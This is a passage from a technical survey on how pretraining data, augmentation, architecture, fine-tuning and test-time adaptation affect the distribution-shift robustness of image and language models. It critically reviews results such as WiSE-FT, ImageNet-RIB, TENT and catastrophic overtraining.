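| Sketches of some other classes in the test's answer list | 19.2 |
| The same sketches and the four other styles | 28.1 |
| Sketches of classes outside the answer list and the four other styles | 36.9 |
| Sketches including the tested classes and the four other styles | 44.3 |

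The four other styles closed a little over two fifths of the gap between training on photographs alone and training on sketches of the tested classes, which is real generalisation to a new style. But accuracy on quick doodles stayed poor even with varied training data, and Kempf and colleagues suggest that doodles share too few features with the other images.

Adding sketches of some other classes did not help and may have done slight harm. A model that has seen sketches of only some of the possible answers can learn that a sketch always shows one of those. When the team instead used sketches of objects that were not possible answers, this shortcut no longer worked and accuracy rose to 36.9%. A pathology model could learn the same kind of shortcut if the pretraining slides from a hospital cover only a few of the diagnoses it must tell apart.

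Varied styles also made classifiers trained with labels more robust in these experiments, but CLIP remained more robust. Captions or the contrastive loss may therefore help somewhat more than Fang and colleagues found.

### Augmentation

Augmentation creates extra variety by altering the training images. AugMix, which Dan Hendrycks, Norman Mu and colleagues introduced in 2019, passes an image $x$ through three random chains of simple edits, such as rotations, shears and reductions in the number of colour levels. It then blends the results with the original:

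$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{k=1}^{3} w_k A_k(x)$$

where $A_k$ is a chain of edits and the weights $w_k$ and $m$ are random. Blending keeps the image recognisable even when a single chain distorts it badly. Training also penalises differences between the model's predictions for the original and for two such blends, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when all three predictions agree. The AugReg transformers in the tint experiments take their name from a related recipe of random edits, blended images and regularisation.

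A linear score shows why the benefit depends on the corruption. Suppose the edits move images along a direction $a$ of length one, and training makes the score $w \cdot x$ ignore that direction, so that $w \cdot a = 0$. A corruption that moves an image by $c$ then changes the score by

$$w\cdot c = w\cdot\big(c - (c\cdot a)\,a\big)$$

Only the part of the corruption $c$ at right angles to the edits $a$ still affects the model. A corruption that points almost the same way as the edits therefore has little effect, but the model is no more robust than before to one that points in an unrelated direction.

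Experiments with real networks show a similar pattern. AugMix leaves out edits that coincide with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, such as changes in brightness and contrast, but the remaining edits can still resemble those corruptions. In 2021, Eric Mintun, Alexander Kirillov and Saining Xie measured the similarity between augmentations and corruptions and found that it strongly predicted how well a network performed on the corruptions. They also found that recent augmentation methods did much worse on new corruptions chosen to look unlike those in ImageNet-C.

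Training images may need to match a corruption's strength as well as its type. Li and colleagues found that training on strongly altered images sometimes protected a model against every milder version of the same change. In other cases it had little effect on the model's accuracy on milder versions, or lowered it.

Evidence suggests that augmentation during pretraining does little to improve robustness to natural shifts. SimCLR and other contrastive methods rely on augmentation throughout pretraining. Fang and colleagues compared such methods, all pretrained on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness, even though the methods use different augmentations.

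### A different architecture

*CLIMP* (Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) replaces both of CLIP's transformers with Mamba networks. Mamba processes its input in sequence and updates a running summary, instead of comparing every part with every other part as a transformer does, so its computation grows more slowly with the size of the input. The image encoder scans each picture along four paths. Shabtay and colleagues argue that this makes it less dependent on spurious patterns, and report that on the ImageNet-O test set, CLIMP outperforms a CLIP model trained on 167 times as much data.

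The claim is based on ImageNet-O scores of 49.8% and 48.1% for two versions of CLIMP, which trained on 12 million pairs, and 42.3% for a CLIP ViT-B/16 trained on LAION's two billion. This comparison is not a fair test of architecture, because CLIMP's image encoder had already been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. ImageNet-O is also the only test on which the main text compares CLIMP with that CLIP model. On ImageNet itself, the Mamba-2 version of CLIMP scores 43.5%. *Neural Priming for Sample-Efficient Adaptation* (Wallingford, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2023) reports 68.3% for a CLIP model with the same size and training data as the ViT-B/16.

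ImageNet-O is also an odd choice for measuring accuracy. It is meant to test whether a classifier detects objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories, and its creators selected pictures that a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified into one of those categories. The main text of *CLIMP* does not explain what counts as a correct answer. If the labels follow the ResNet-50's predictions, a high score would mean that a model makes the same mistakes as the ResNet-50.

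The comparison with transformers trained on the same 12 million pairs is much fairer, since their image encoders were also first trained on ImageNet. The table compares the Mamba-2 version with the strongest of these transformers.

| Test set | CLIMP (%) | Transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.0 | 34.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 46.6 | 47.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 15.6 | 16.3 |
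| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.0 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet-O | 49.8 | 40.1 |

CLIMP's lead on ImageNet-V2 is about the same as its lead on ImageNet, so the ImageNet-V2 lead reflects higher accuracy in general. On renditions, ImageNet-A and sketches, the transformer is slightly ahead despite its lower ImageNet accuracy. The better version of CLIMP, which uses the original Mamba for text, averages 35.2% over the five shifted sets, against 33.2% for the transformer. Without ImageNet-O, that lead falls from two points to about half a point.

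The text encoders differ too, because the transformers used a Llama language model. With Llama as the text encoder for both, the Mamba image encoder averaged 26.1% over 28 classification datasets and the transformer 27.3%. The Mamba image encoder scored higher only when paired with the original Mamba language model, at 29.6% to 28.1%. Matching the two encoders may help somewhat, but the experiments do not show that scanning an image makes a model more robust.

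### A different loss

CLIP's loss compares each image with captions but puts no direct constraint on how images relate to one another. An earlier method, CyCLIP, adds two penalties for each pair of examples $i$ and $j$:

$$(I_i\cdot T_j - I_j\cdot T_i)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (I_i\cdot I_j - T_i\cdot T_j)^2$$

The second penalty pushes the similarity between two images towards the similarity between their captions. This can go wrong when similar pictures have unrelated captions, for example if one caption names an aeroplane and the other only mentions "digital art". *AspectCLIP* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts the captions into four groups by meaning before training. It applies the full penalties only within a group, and compares each example with other groups only through each group's average.

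The 15% improvement that Yao and colleagues report on ImageNet-V2 is relative. Accuracy rose 3.1 points, from 21.05% with CyCLIP to 24.18%. On sketches it rose only 0.4 points, from 11.66% to 12.05%. All the models were ResNet-50s trained on three million pairs, and they chose the weight of one penalty by comparing scores on some of the same test sets.

The ImageNet-V2 result also needs checking. AspectCLIP's top five guesses included the correct answer for 45.4% of ImageNet-V2 images but only 41.7% of ordinary ImageNet images. Models nearly always do worse on ImageNet-V2, as CLIP and CyCLIP did in the same experiments. ImageNet-V2 comes in several versions of different difficulty, so AspectCLIP may have been tested on an easier one. Until someone repeats the test, the result is weak evidence that the new loss improves robustness.

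### Language models

Early work on text reached similar conclusions about data. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks et al., 2020) compared pretrained transformers such as BERT with older text classifiers on seven datasets. The transformers lost much less accuracy under distribution shift. More varied pretraining data could improve robustness, but larger models were not always more robust. All the models were trained on a task before testing, so the results do not isolate the robustness of the pretrained models before adaptation.

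Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied language models without fine-tuning, using more than 6,000 checkpoints saved during training. They measured loss instead of accuracy and plotted each model's loss on one body of text against its loss on another, or on the correct answers to benchmark questions. The points followed a curve of the form

$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

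where $L_x$ and $L_y$ are the two losses, $E_x$ and $E_y$ are the lowest values that training on the given data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ come from fitting the curve. With $\kappa = 1$ it is a straight line, much like the accuracy trends for images.

The team then changed one part of the training at a time and checked whether the new models fell on a new curve. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Even removing duplicates from The Pile, a large text collection, moved it slightly. Replacing a Llama transformer with Mamba made very little difference, and neither model size nor optimiser settings had much effect.

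Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into units, also had only a small effect once the team measured loss per byte to make results comparable across tokenisers. Some public models deviated from the curves, possibly because they share weights between their input and output layers.

These results imply that two language models trained on the same data to the same loss will do about equally well on other text, whichever of the tested architectures they use. This fits the image results, including the small differences between CLIMP and the transformers trained on the same pairs. However, the models trained for the study had only about 420 million parameters, so the rule could fail for much larger ones.

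The curves also do not show which pretraining data make a language model more robust. The main plots use loss on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as the reference for every model. A model trained on The Pile is at a disadvantage on that text, so its points move sideways whether or not it does better on the benchmarks. Mayilvahanan and colleagues say that a different reference would not change the finding that data matter most, but it could change which dataset looks best.

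A model's loss can also fall without it answering more questions correctly. One Mamba model followed its curve closely on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, but never did better than guessing.

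## What fine-tuning and test-time adaptation do to natural robustness

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate on ImageNet and usually less accurate on images that look different from ImageNet's. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues measured both effects on a large CLIP transformer in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021). The zero-shot model scored 76.6% on ImageNet and averaged 73.4% over five shifted test sets. After full fine-tuning, it scored 86.2% on ImageNet and averaged 68.6% on the shifted sets. A linear probe on the same model scored 85.2% on ImageNet and averaged 72.6% on the shifted sets.

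### How a new head distorts good features

At the start of fine-tuning, a network has a pretrained encoder and a new final layer, the head, whose weights are usually random or zero. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, worked out what happens when gradient descent trains both together.

Take a linear encoder $B$ and a head $v$, so that the prediction for an input $x$ is $v \cdot Bx$. With the squared loss, the gradient of one example with respect to the encoder is

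$$2\,(v\cdot Bx - y)\;v\,x^{\top}$$

The bracketed term is the prediction error. An untrained head makes large errors even when the features are perfect, so the encoder receives large updates that compensate for the head. The last factor is the input. If no training input $x$ has a component along a direction $u$, then $x^{\top}u = 0$ and the features $Bu$ do not change, much as in the initialisation theorem. The features therefore change for inputs like the training data but not for inputs in new directions, and the same head must work for both.

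In a small example of the damage, the encoder computes the single feature $x_1 + x_2$, and the correct output is $2(x_1 + x_2)$. Pretraining has found the right feature, and only the factor of 2 is missing. Every training input is $(1,0)$, with the correct output 2. A linear probe learns the head $v = 2$, which also gives the correct output of 2 on the new input $(0,1)$.

Full fine-tuning starts from $v = 0$ and also trains the encoder's weights $b_1$ and $b_2$, which both start at 1. The head and $b_1$ grow together until $v b_1 = 2$. With very small steps, $v^2 - b_1^2$ stays at its initial value of $-1$, so training ends at $v \approx 1.25$ and $b_1 \approx 1.60$. The training error is then zero, but $b_2$ is still 1, so the output for $(0,1)$ is 1.25 instead of 2.

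Stopping earlier would not help, because the head is even smaller at every earlier point. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this result for linear networks. If the features are perfect and the shifted data extend into directions missing from the training data, linear probing has no error under shift, while fine-tuning from a random head has some error throughout training. If the features are imperfect, fine-tuning fits the reference data better, because a probe cannot correct them.

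Based on the proof, a possible remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. In the example, the head then starts at 2 and the error is zero, so fine-tuning changes no weights.

### Probing, fine-tuning, or one after the other

Kumar and colleagues compared the three procedures on ten shifts. They used a CLIP transformer for ImageNet, and ResNet-50s with several kinds of pretraining for the rest. The table gives accuracies in percent.

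| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sets, average of six | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Shifted sets, average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 to its close copy CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL, another photo set | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| Sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
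| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| Broad categories such as "fruit", with new subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators had tried to copy the reference data. This fits the theory, since close copies contain few directions that are absent from the reference data.

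The average gap of 6.9 points comes mostly from the sketch task, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. On the other seven sets, linear probing was ahead by only 1.2 points on average. In the sketch task, linear probing also scored higher on the reference data (89.4% against 84.5%), so full fine-tuning may have worked badly with the roughly 20,000 training images. The combined procedure was best or roughly tied for best on all ten shifts, since its deficit on the broad categories is within the variation between runs.

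Two further checks support the explanation to different degrees. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate with the shifted test data, which no real user could do, raised full fine-tuning's accuracy only to 61.3%, against 67.1% for linear probing. In a second check, on animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of reference images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The linear theory predicts that features in new directions do not move, but the shifted images' features moved almost 90% as far as the reference images' features. Linear probing before fine-tuning cut both distances to about a twentieth, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

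However, an untrained head cannot be the whole explanation. Wortsman and colleagues started fine-tuning with a head that came from CLIP's text encoder and already classified ImageNet well, and the model still lost 4.8 points under shift.

### Averaging the weights from before and after

How much robustness a model loses in fine-tuning depends heavily on the training settings and can't be judged from reference accuracy. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten epochs, learning rates of $3\times10^{-5}$ and $3\times10^{-6}$ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy under shift differed by as much as 8 points. A developer who chooses settings by ImageNet accuracy could easily end up with the less robust model.

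Their method, WiSE-FT, fine-tunes as usual and then averages the new weights $\theta_1$ with the original ones $\theta_0$:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

The result is one ordinary network, so running it takes no extra compute. The team recommends $\alpha = 0.5$ when nothing is known about the shift. The table shows the large CLIP model's accuracy in percent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average of the two |
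|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | 89.4 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | 79.9 |

The averaged model is more accurate than both of the original models on every test set. The second model's training started from the first model's weights, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. By contrast, averaging the weights of two networks trained from different random starting points gives a network no better than guessing.

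The benefit of averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot models' weights is easiest to explain when only the final layer has changed, because averaging the weights is then the same as averaging the models' outputs. The fine-tuned model is more confident on ImageNet, and the zero-shot model is more confident on most of the shifted sets. When they disagree, the averaged output therefore tends to follow the model better suited to the images. Nobody has shown that this explanation holds when every layer changes.

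WiSE-FT also beat ordinary fine-tuning by 3.5 points on the WILDS satellite images and 6.2 points on the camera traps, even though zero-shot CLIP scored below 30% on both. The starting model can be poor at the task, but it needs a classification head for the task so that its weights can be averaged with the fine-tuned model's. For models without a text encoder, researchers average a linear-probed model with the model fine-tuned from it.

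### ImageNet-RIB

Many users have far fewer training images than ImageNet contains. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark built around smaller fine-tuning sets. It uses eight shifted versions of ImageNet: V2, A, R, Sketch, C, ObjectNet, and two sets of restyled ImageNet photographs, Cartoon and Drawing.

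The procedure is to fine-tune a model on one of the eight sets and test it on the other seven. If $A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}$ is the accuracy on set $j$ beforehand and $A_i^{(j)}$ the accuracy after fine-tuning on set $i$, the robustness improvement is

$$RI_i = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(A_i^{(j)} - A_{\text{pre}}^{(j)}\Big)$$

Averaging $RI_i$ over all eight choices of fine-tuning set gives the model's final score. The score is therefore an average of relative robustness.

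The table gives this score, in percentage points, for ViT-B/16 models with different pretraining. The ImageNet-21K model was pretrained on 14 million labelled images, and both ImageNet models used the AugReg training recipe. The last row is for a model whose weights are the average of those of the original model, the fine-tuned model and two more versions trained with a penalty on forgetting.

| Adaptation method | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | OpenAI's CLIP | LAION-2B CLIP |
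|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | +2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.6 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
| Average of four versions | +3.9 | +2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

Before fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model had an average accuracy of about 60% on the eight sets, compared with 42% for the ImageNet-1K model. After full fine-tuning, the LAION-2B model averaged about 22% and the ImageNet-1K model 43%. The LAION-2B model's high starting accuracy explains little of its drop, because the ImageNet-21K model started at about 57% and lost only 5.5 points.

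Probing before fine-tuning barely helped the CLIP models. All the models in the table had already trained on ImageNet's labels and kept the classification head from that training, so none started with the random head that the method is meant to fix.

Some of the eight sets also overlap. ImageNet-C, Cartoon and Drawing alter the same ImageNet validation photographs, and ImageNet-R shares images with Sketch. A model fine-tuned on one set can therefore recognise some pictures in another. This probably inflates small gains such as the +1.3, but it cannot explain the losses.

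### Is pretraining size really to blame?

Every CLIP model in the main table had an extra round of ImageNet training, which could have made them fragile. Hwang and colleagues therefore repeated the test without that training, using CLIP's text-derived head. The LAION-2B transformer still lost 37.4 points, so the extra training was not the cause.

The next table compares smaller CLIP transformers (ViT-B/32), also without the extra round. It shows average accuracy on the eight sets in percent.

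| Pretraining set | Before | After full fine-tuning | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, 100 million pairs | 38.6 | 31.3 | −7.3 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 42.6 | 18.8 | −23.8 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 48.7 | 15.7 | −33.0 |

The loss grows with the size of the pretraining set when the training method and architecture stay the same. It also depends on the architecture. A ConvNeXt, which is a convolutional network, lost 16.9 points after pretraining on the same two billion pairs, less than half as much as the ViT-B/16.

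Small fine-tuning sets make the problem much worse. When the team fine-tuned the LAION-2B model on subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell sharply with few images per class, both on ImageNet itself and under shift, and recovered as the subsets grew. Fine-tuning on ImageNet's validation set, which consists of ordinary photographs, also greatly reduced accuracy, so unusual image styles were not the cause. The model's accuracy on ImageNet-V2 fell from 75.6% to 59.4%, even though ImageNet-V2 closely imitates those photographs.

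That last result looks more like failed training than a model specialising in its new task. The benchmark trains nearly every method with the same recipe of ten epochs of plain gradient descent with momentum, at a learning rate of 0.001. One LoRA result also suggests that training failed. Without the extra ImageNet round, LoRA took the LAION-2B transformer from an average of 53.5% to about 1%. With the extra round, LoRA lowered the average by 3.6 points.

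Hwang and colleagues did vary the recipe, and they report that a much smaller learning rate did not prevent the forgetting. When they chose the best epoch using held-out images from the fine-tuning set, the loss was 40.4 points. This second check is weak because the WiSE-FT experiments showed that accuracy on the fine-tuning distribution is a poor guide to robustness. A fairer comparison would tune the optimiser and learning rate separately for each starting model. One possible explanation for the whole pattern is that longer pretraining makes weights more sensitive to change, so the same recipe harms some models more than others.

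The linear probing row matters most for someone choosing a model. After linear probing, the LAION-2B model averaged about 58% under shift, far above the ImageNet-1K model's best result and about the same as the ImageNet-21K model's best, which came from averaging four versions. Starting from the most robust model was therefore still a good choice, provided that adaptation did not change the encoder. However, linear probing tends to give lower accuracy on the fine-tuning set itself.

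### When labelled images are scarce

In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) asked which starting model is best when a user has only thousands of labelled images. They used 1, 5 or about 13 images per class from ImageNet, 1,370 to 25,931 camera-trap photographs, and 3,000 to 30,000 of the lymph node patches.

The winner changed with the dataset:

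- On ImageNet's shifted sets, CLIP was the most robust, as in earlier studies with full training sets.
- On camera traps and tissue, a transformer that had learned from ImageNet images without labels, using a method called DINO, beat a CLIP transformer of the same size. It did so on both familiar and shifted data.
- On tissue, the small DINO transformer also beat the larger one.

Robust fine-tuning methods were also less dependable with little data. On the tissue images, they often helped with the full training set but failed with 3,000 or 15,000 examples, except for WiSE-FT applied to CLIP. WiSE-FT was also the only method that significantly improved CLIP's robustness on the camera-trap images, and it did so with both full and small training sets.

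Singh and colleagues count a method as an improvement only if it raises both effective and relative robustness. Effective robustness is a doubtful measure for tissue images, because accuracy at the familiar hospitals predicts accuracy at a new one poorly. The differences in plain accuracy don't have this problem, and they suggest that a pathology laboratory with a few thousand labelled patches should compare several starting models on slides from another hospital, rather than assume that the best model on ImageNet will also be best there.

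### Adapting without labels

Test-time adaptation has no labels at all, so the starting model's own predictions have to take their place. A widely used method, TENT, which Dequan Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, adjusts the normalisation layers to make the predictions more confident. For each batch of $N$ images, it takes a gradient step that lowers the average entropy:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

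where $p_{ic}$ is the probability that the model gives class $c$ for image $i$. Entropy is highest when all classes are equally likely and zero when the model is certain.

With two classes and one image, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $z$ be the model's score and $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ the probability of the first class. Then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p\,(1-p)$$

Lowering the entropy increases a positive score and decreases a negative one. If $p = 0.70$, then $z \approx 0.85$, and a step of size 1 on the score raises $p$ to about 0.74, whether or not the first class is correct. Updating on a single image can therefore only reinforce the model's first answer for that image. Wrong answers can change only because all images share the same weights, so an update from other images can move an image across the decision boundary. This works if most of the confident predictions are right. Otherwise,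 the model trains on its own mistakes, which researchers call confirmation bias.

*When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) proposes learning from the structure of the features instead. Its method corrected the predictions for many images that the source model had misclassified, which the paper interprets as a sign of less confirmation bias.

### When test-time adaptation helps and when it harms

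TENT also recalculates the averages and spreads that the normalisation layers use, taking them from the current batch instead of the training data. This step needs no predictions and accounts for most of the accuracy gain. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, separated the effects of the two parts on CIFAR-10-C, which has 15 corruptions at five strengths, using 10,000 images for each of the 75 conditions. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

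| Strength | No adaptation | New statistics only | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 90.37 | 90.87 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 86.50 | 87.55 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 79.56 | 81.42 |

TENT raised accuracy by 13.29 points on average, and the new normalisation statistics alone accounted for 12.17 of them. The largest gains came where the source model was worst. On the strongest impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 66.96%. The new statistics had already raised it to 63.73% before entropy minimisation had any effect, so the predictions that TENT sharpened were mostly right. The result is therefore compatible with the idea that adaptation needs good first predictions, even though the source model's own predictions were mostly wrong.

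TENT reduced accuracy in six of the 75 conditions, and the new statistics alone did so in seven. These were mild changes, such as slight fog or brightening, on which the source model already scored around 90% or more. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that sharpening predictions that are already correct and confident gains little and can overshoot. But most of the harm came from replacing good stored statistics with noisier estimates from a batch of 200 images. In their example, mild brightening, accuracy fell by 1.14 points with TENT and by 0.79 with the new statistics alone, so sharpening accounts for only 0.35 points. The study covers one benchmark and one source model.

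### Weaker source models and longer streams

In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) tested the dependence on the source model more directly. They added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of their source models and ran the same adaptation methods from each damaged copy. In most cases, a weaker source model meant lower accuracy after adaptation. Sójka and colleagues report that Hao Zhao, Yuejiang Liu and colleagues had already found in 2023 that test-time adaptation generally depends strongly on the quality of the source model.

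Adding noise to a model isolates the effect of its starting quality better than comparing different models does, because the architecture and training history stay the same. However, noise may not reproduce the faults of a model with too little pretraining. Lower final accuracy also does not prove that adaptation improved the noisy models less, since they started with lower accuracy.

The team mainly studied what happens when adaptation continues for a long time. They repeated the usual sequence of 15 corruptions 20 times without resetting the model, and measured average accuracy over the whole run.

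| Benchmark | No adaptation (%) | TENT, one pass (%) | TENT, 20 passes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 56.5 | 77.8 | 20.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 18.0 | 37.3 | 11.1 |

Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse, but their longest run had 256 batches. Twenty passes through CIFAR-10-C at a batch size of 64 take nearly 47,000 batches.

Many newer methods try to prevent collapse with a second copy of the model, the teacher, whose predictions guide the copy being trained. After each batch, the teacher moves slightly towards the student:

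$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n = \beta\,\theta^{\text{teacher}}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{\text{student}}_n$$

With the usual $\beta = 0.999$, the original weights' direct share of the teacher after $n$ batches is $0.999^n$, which is below 1% after 5,000 batches. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of past students, including their errors. Sójka and colleagues compared four such methods on five long benchmarks at two batch sizes. In 21 of the 40 cases, the model ended up at least one point less accurate than with no adaptation.

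Keeping the teacher fixed at the starting model reduced this to three cases. A fixed teacher also ties the student more closely to the starting model, which can limit the student's improvement. The method CoTTA averaged 52.8% on the long ImageNet-C run with a moving teacher and 35.4% with a fixed one. But over 100 passes through CIFAR-10-C, even a very slowly moving teacher eventually did worse than the fixed one.

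### Test-time adaptation of CLIP

CLIP's transformers have no batch normalisation, so the step that produced most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C cannot be used. Many methods instead make altered copies of each test image, keep those on which CLIP is most confident, and adjust the text prompt or the class embeddings to lower prediction entropy. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 20 methods on a ViT-B/16.

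| Method | ImageNet (%) | Four natural shifts (%) | ImageNet-C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.72 | 57.20 | 25.51 |
| TPT, which adjusts the prompt | 68.85 | 59.91 | 25.55 |
| TPS, which shifts the class embeddings | 70.29 | 63.01 | 27.43 |
| BATCLIP, which updates the encoders | 66.92 | 57.46 | 30.91 |

TPS had the highest average accuracy on natural shifts, 5.8 points above zero-shot CLIP, but it also gained 3.6 points on ordinary ImageNet. Much of its gain therefore comes from better classification in general. On corrupted images, where three quarters of CLIP's initial predictions are wrong, TPS gained less than two points and TPT almost nothing.

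In these experiments, batches with lower entropy tended to have higher accuracy. Removing the filter that selected altered copies by CLIP's confidence lowered accuracy by about 3.0 points for TPT and 7.8 for TPS. More gradient steps brought diminishing gains, and updating the parameters continuously without resets again led to collapse. On ImageNet-C, two methods ended below 5% accuracy, far worse than unchanged CLIP.

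## Sensitivity of the weights and flatter pretraining

In ImageNet-RIB, the CLIP models with the most pretraining data lost the most accuracy during fine-tuning. Language models can show a similar pattern, and for these models researchers have measured how much of it comes from weights that are sensitive to change.

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took published checkpoints from throughout the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, and trained them to follow instructions (instruction tuning), choosing the best learning rate for each. Before instruction tuning, the model improved steadily with more pretraining text. Afterwards, compared with the checkpoint pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), the one pretrained on 3 trillion scored over 2% lower on several standard benchmarks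 and was up to 3% worse at following instructions. Its benchmark scores were only about as good as those of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Springer and colleagues call it catastrophic overtraining when pretraining beyond some point makes the adapted model worse.

The result depended on the task. When the team trained the checkpoints to answer questions about images, longer pretraining kept raising scores on that task. But it also made the models forget more, and it lowered their final scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning.

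The effect did not appear in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. In the smaller model it began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while the larger model was trained on only about 430 per parameter. If the onset depends on that ratio, the larger model was still far from reaching it.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later ones differ in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens. Springer and colleagues acknowledged this and trained smaller models to remove the difference in learning rate.

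### Progressive sensitivity

The small models had 15 to 90 million parameters and trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens, with the learning rate falling to zero in every run. The team added Gaussian noise to the finished weights and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on ordinary web text. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models that had been pretrained for longer, a pattern the team calls progressive sensitivity.

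Without noise, the models kept improving as pretraining went on. Their sensitivity to noise also grew, at first more slowly than they improved and later faster, so their perplexity with noise added fell and then rose. With more noise, the rise began earlier.

Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave similar curves. Choosing the best learning rate for each task helped, but as pretraining got longer, perplexity on web text still eventually rose for four of the six tasks, and perplexity on the task itself rose for two. A learning rate below the best one could preserve more of the old knowledge, with somewhat worse performance on the new task.

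A two-layer linear network shows where the U can come from. The network multiplies its input by $W_1W_2$, where both matrices are $d$ by $d$, and has to learn a target map whose features have strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$. When training starts from small weights, the network learns these features one at a time, strongest first. Suppose it has learned $n$ of them, with each feature's strength split equally between the layers, and somebody adds noise of standard deviation $\gamma$ to every weight. The expected squared error is then

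$$\sum_{i>n}\sigma_i^2 \;+\; 2d\gamma^2\sum_{i\le n}\sigma_i \;+\; \text{constant}$$

The first sum is the error from features not yet learned. The second is the error caused by the noise. This error grows with every feature learned, because each layer multiplies the noise in the other. Learning feature $n$ therefore changes the total error by $\sigma_n(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)$.

With $d = 100$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, the term $2d\gamma^2$ is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the error by 3, and a feature of strength 0.1 raises it by 0.04. The strong features that the network learns early therefore lower the error even with the noise, while the weak ones it learns late raise it.

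Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for fine-tuning when the new task differs enough from pretraining. Penalizing movement away from the initial weights delays the damage but makes the network worse at the new task.

### Distance and curvature

Real networks are not linear, but a standard approximation applies to any small change in the weights. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it to estimate forgetting, which they define as the rise in the pretraining loss $L$. If fine-tuning moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

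$$L(\theta+\Delta) \approx L(\theta) + \nabla L(\theta)^{\top}\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top}H\Delta$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. After long pretraining the gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ is small, so the middle term nearly vanishes. Writing $\kappa = \Delta^{\top}H\Delta/\|\Delta\|^2$ for the curvature in the direction of the move, we get

$$\text{forgetting} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

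Take two invented models, a sharp one with a slightly better pretraining loss and a flat one.

| | Sharp model | Flat model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss before fine-tuning | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| Curvature in the fine-tuning direction | 6 | 1 |
| Forgetting after a move of length 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| Loss after a move of length 0.4 | 3.38 | 3.03 |
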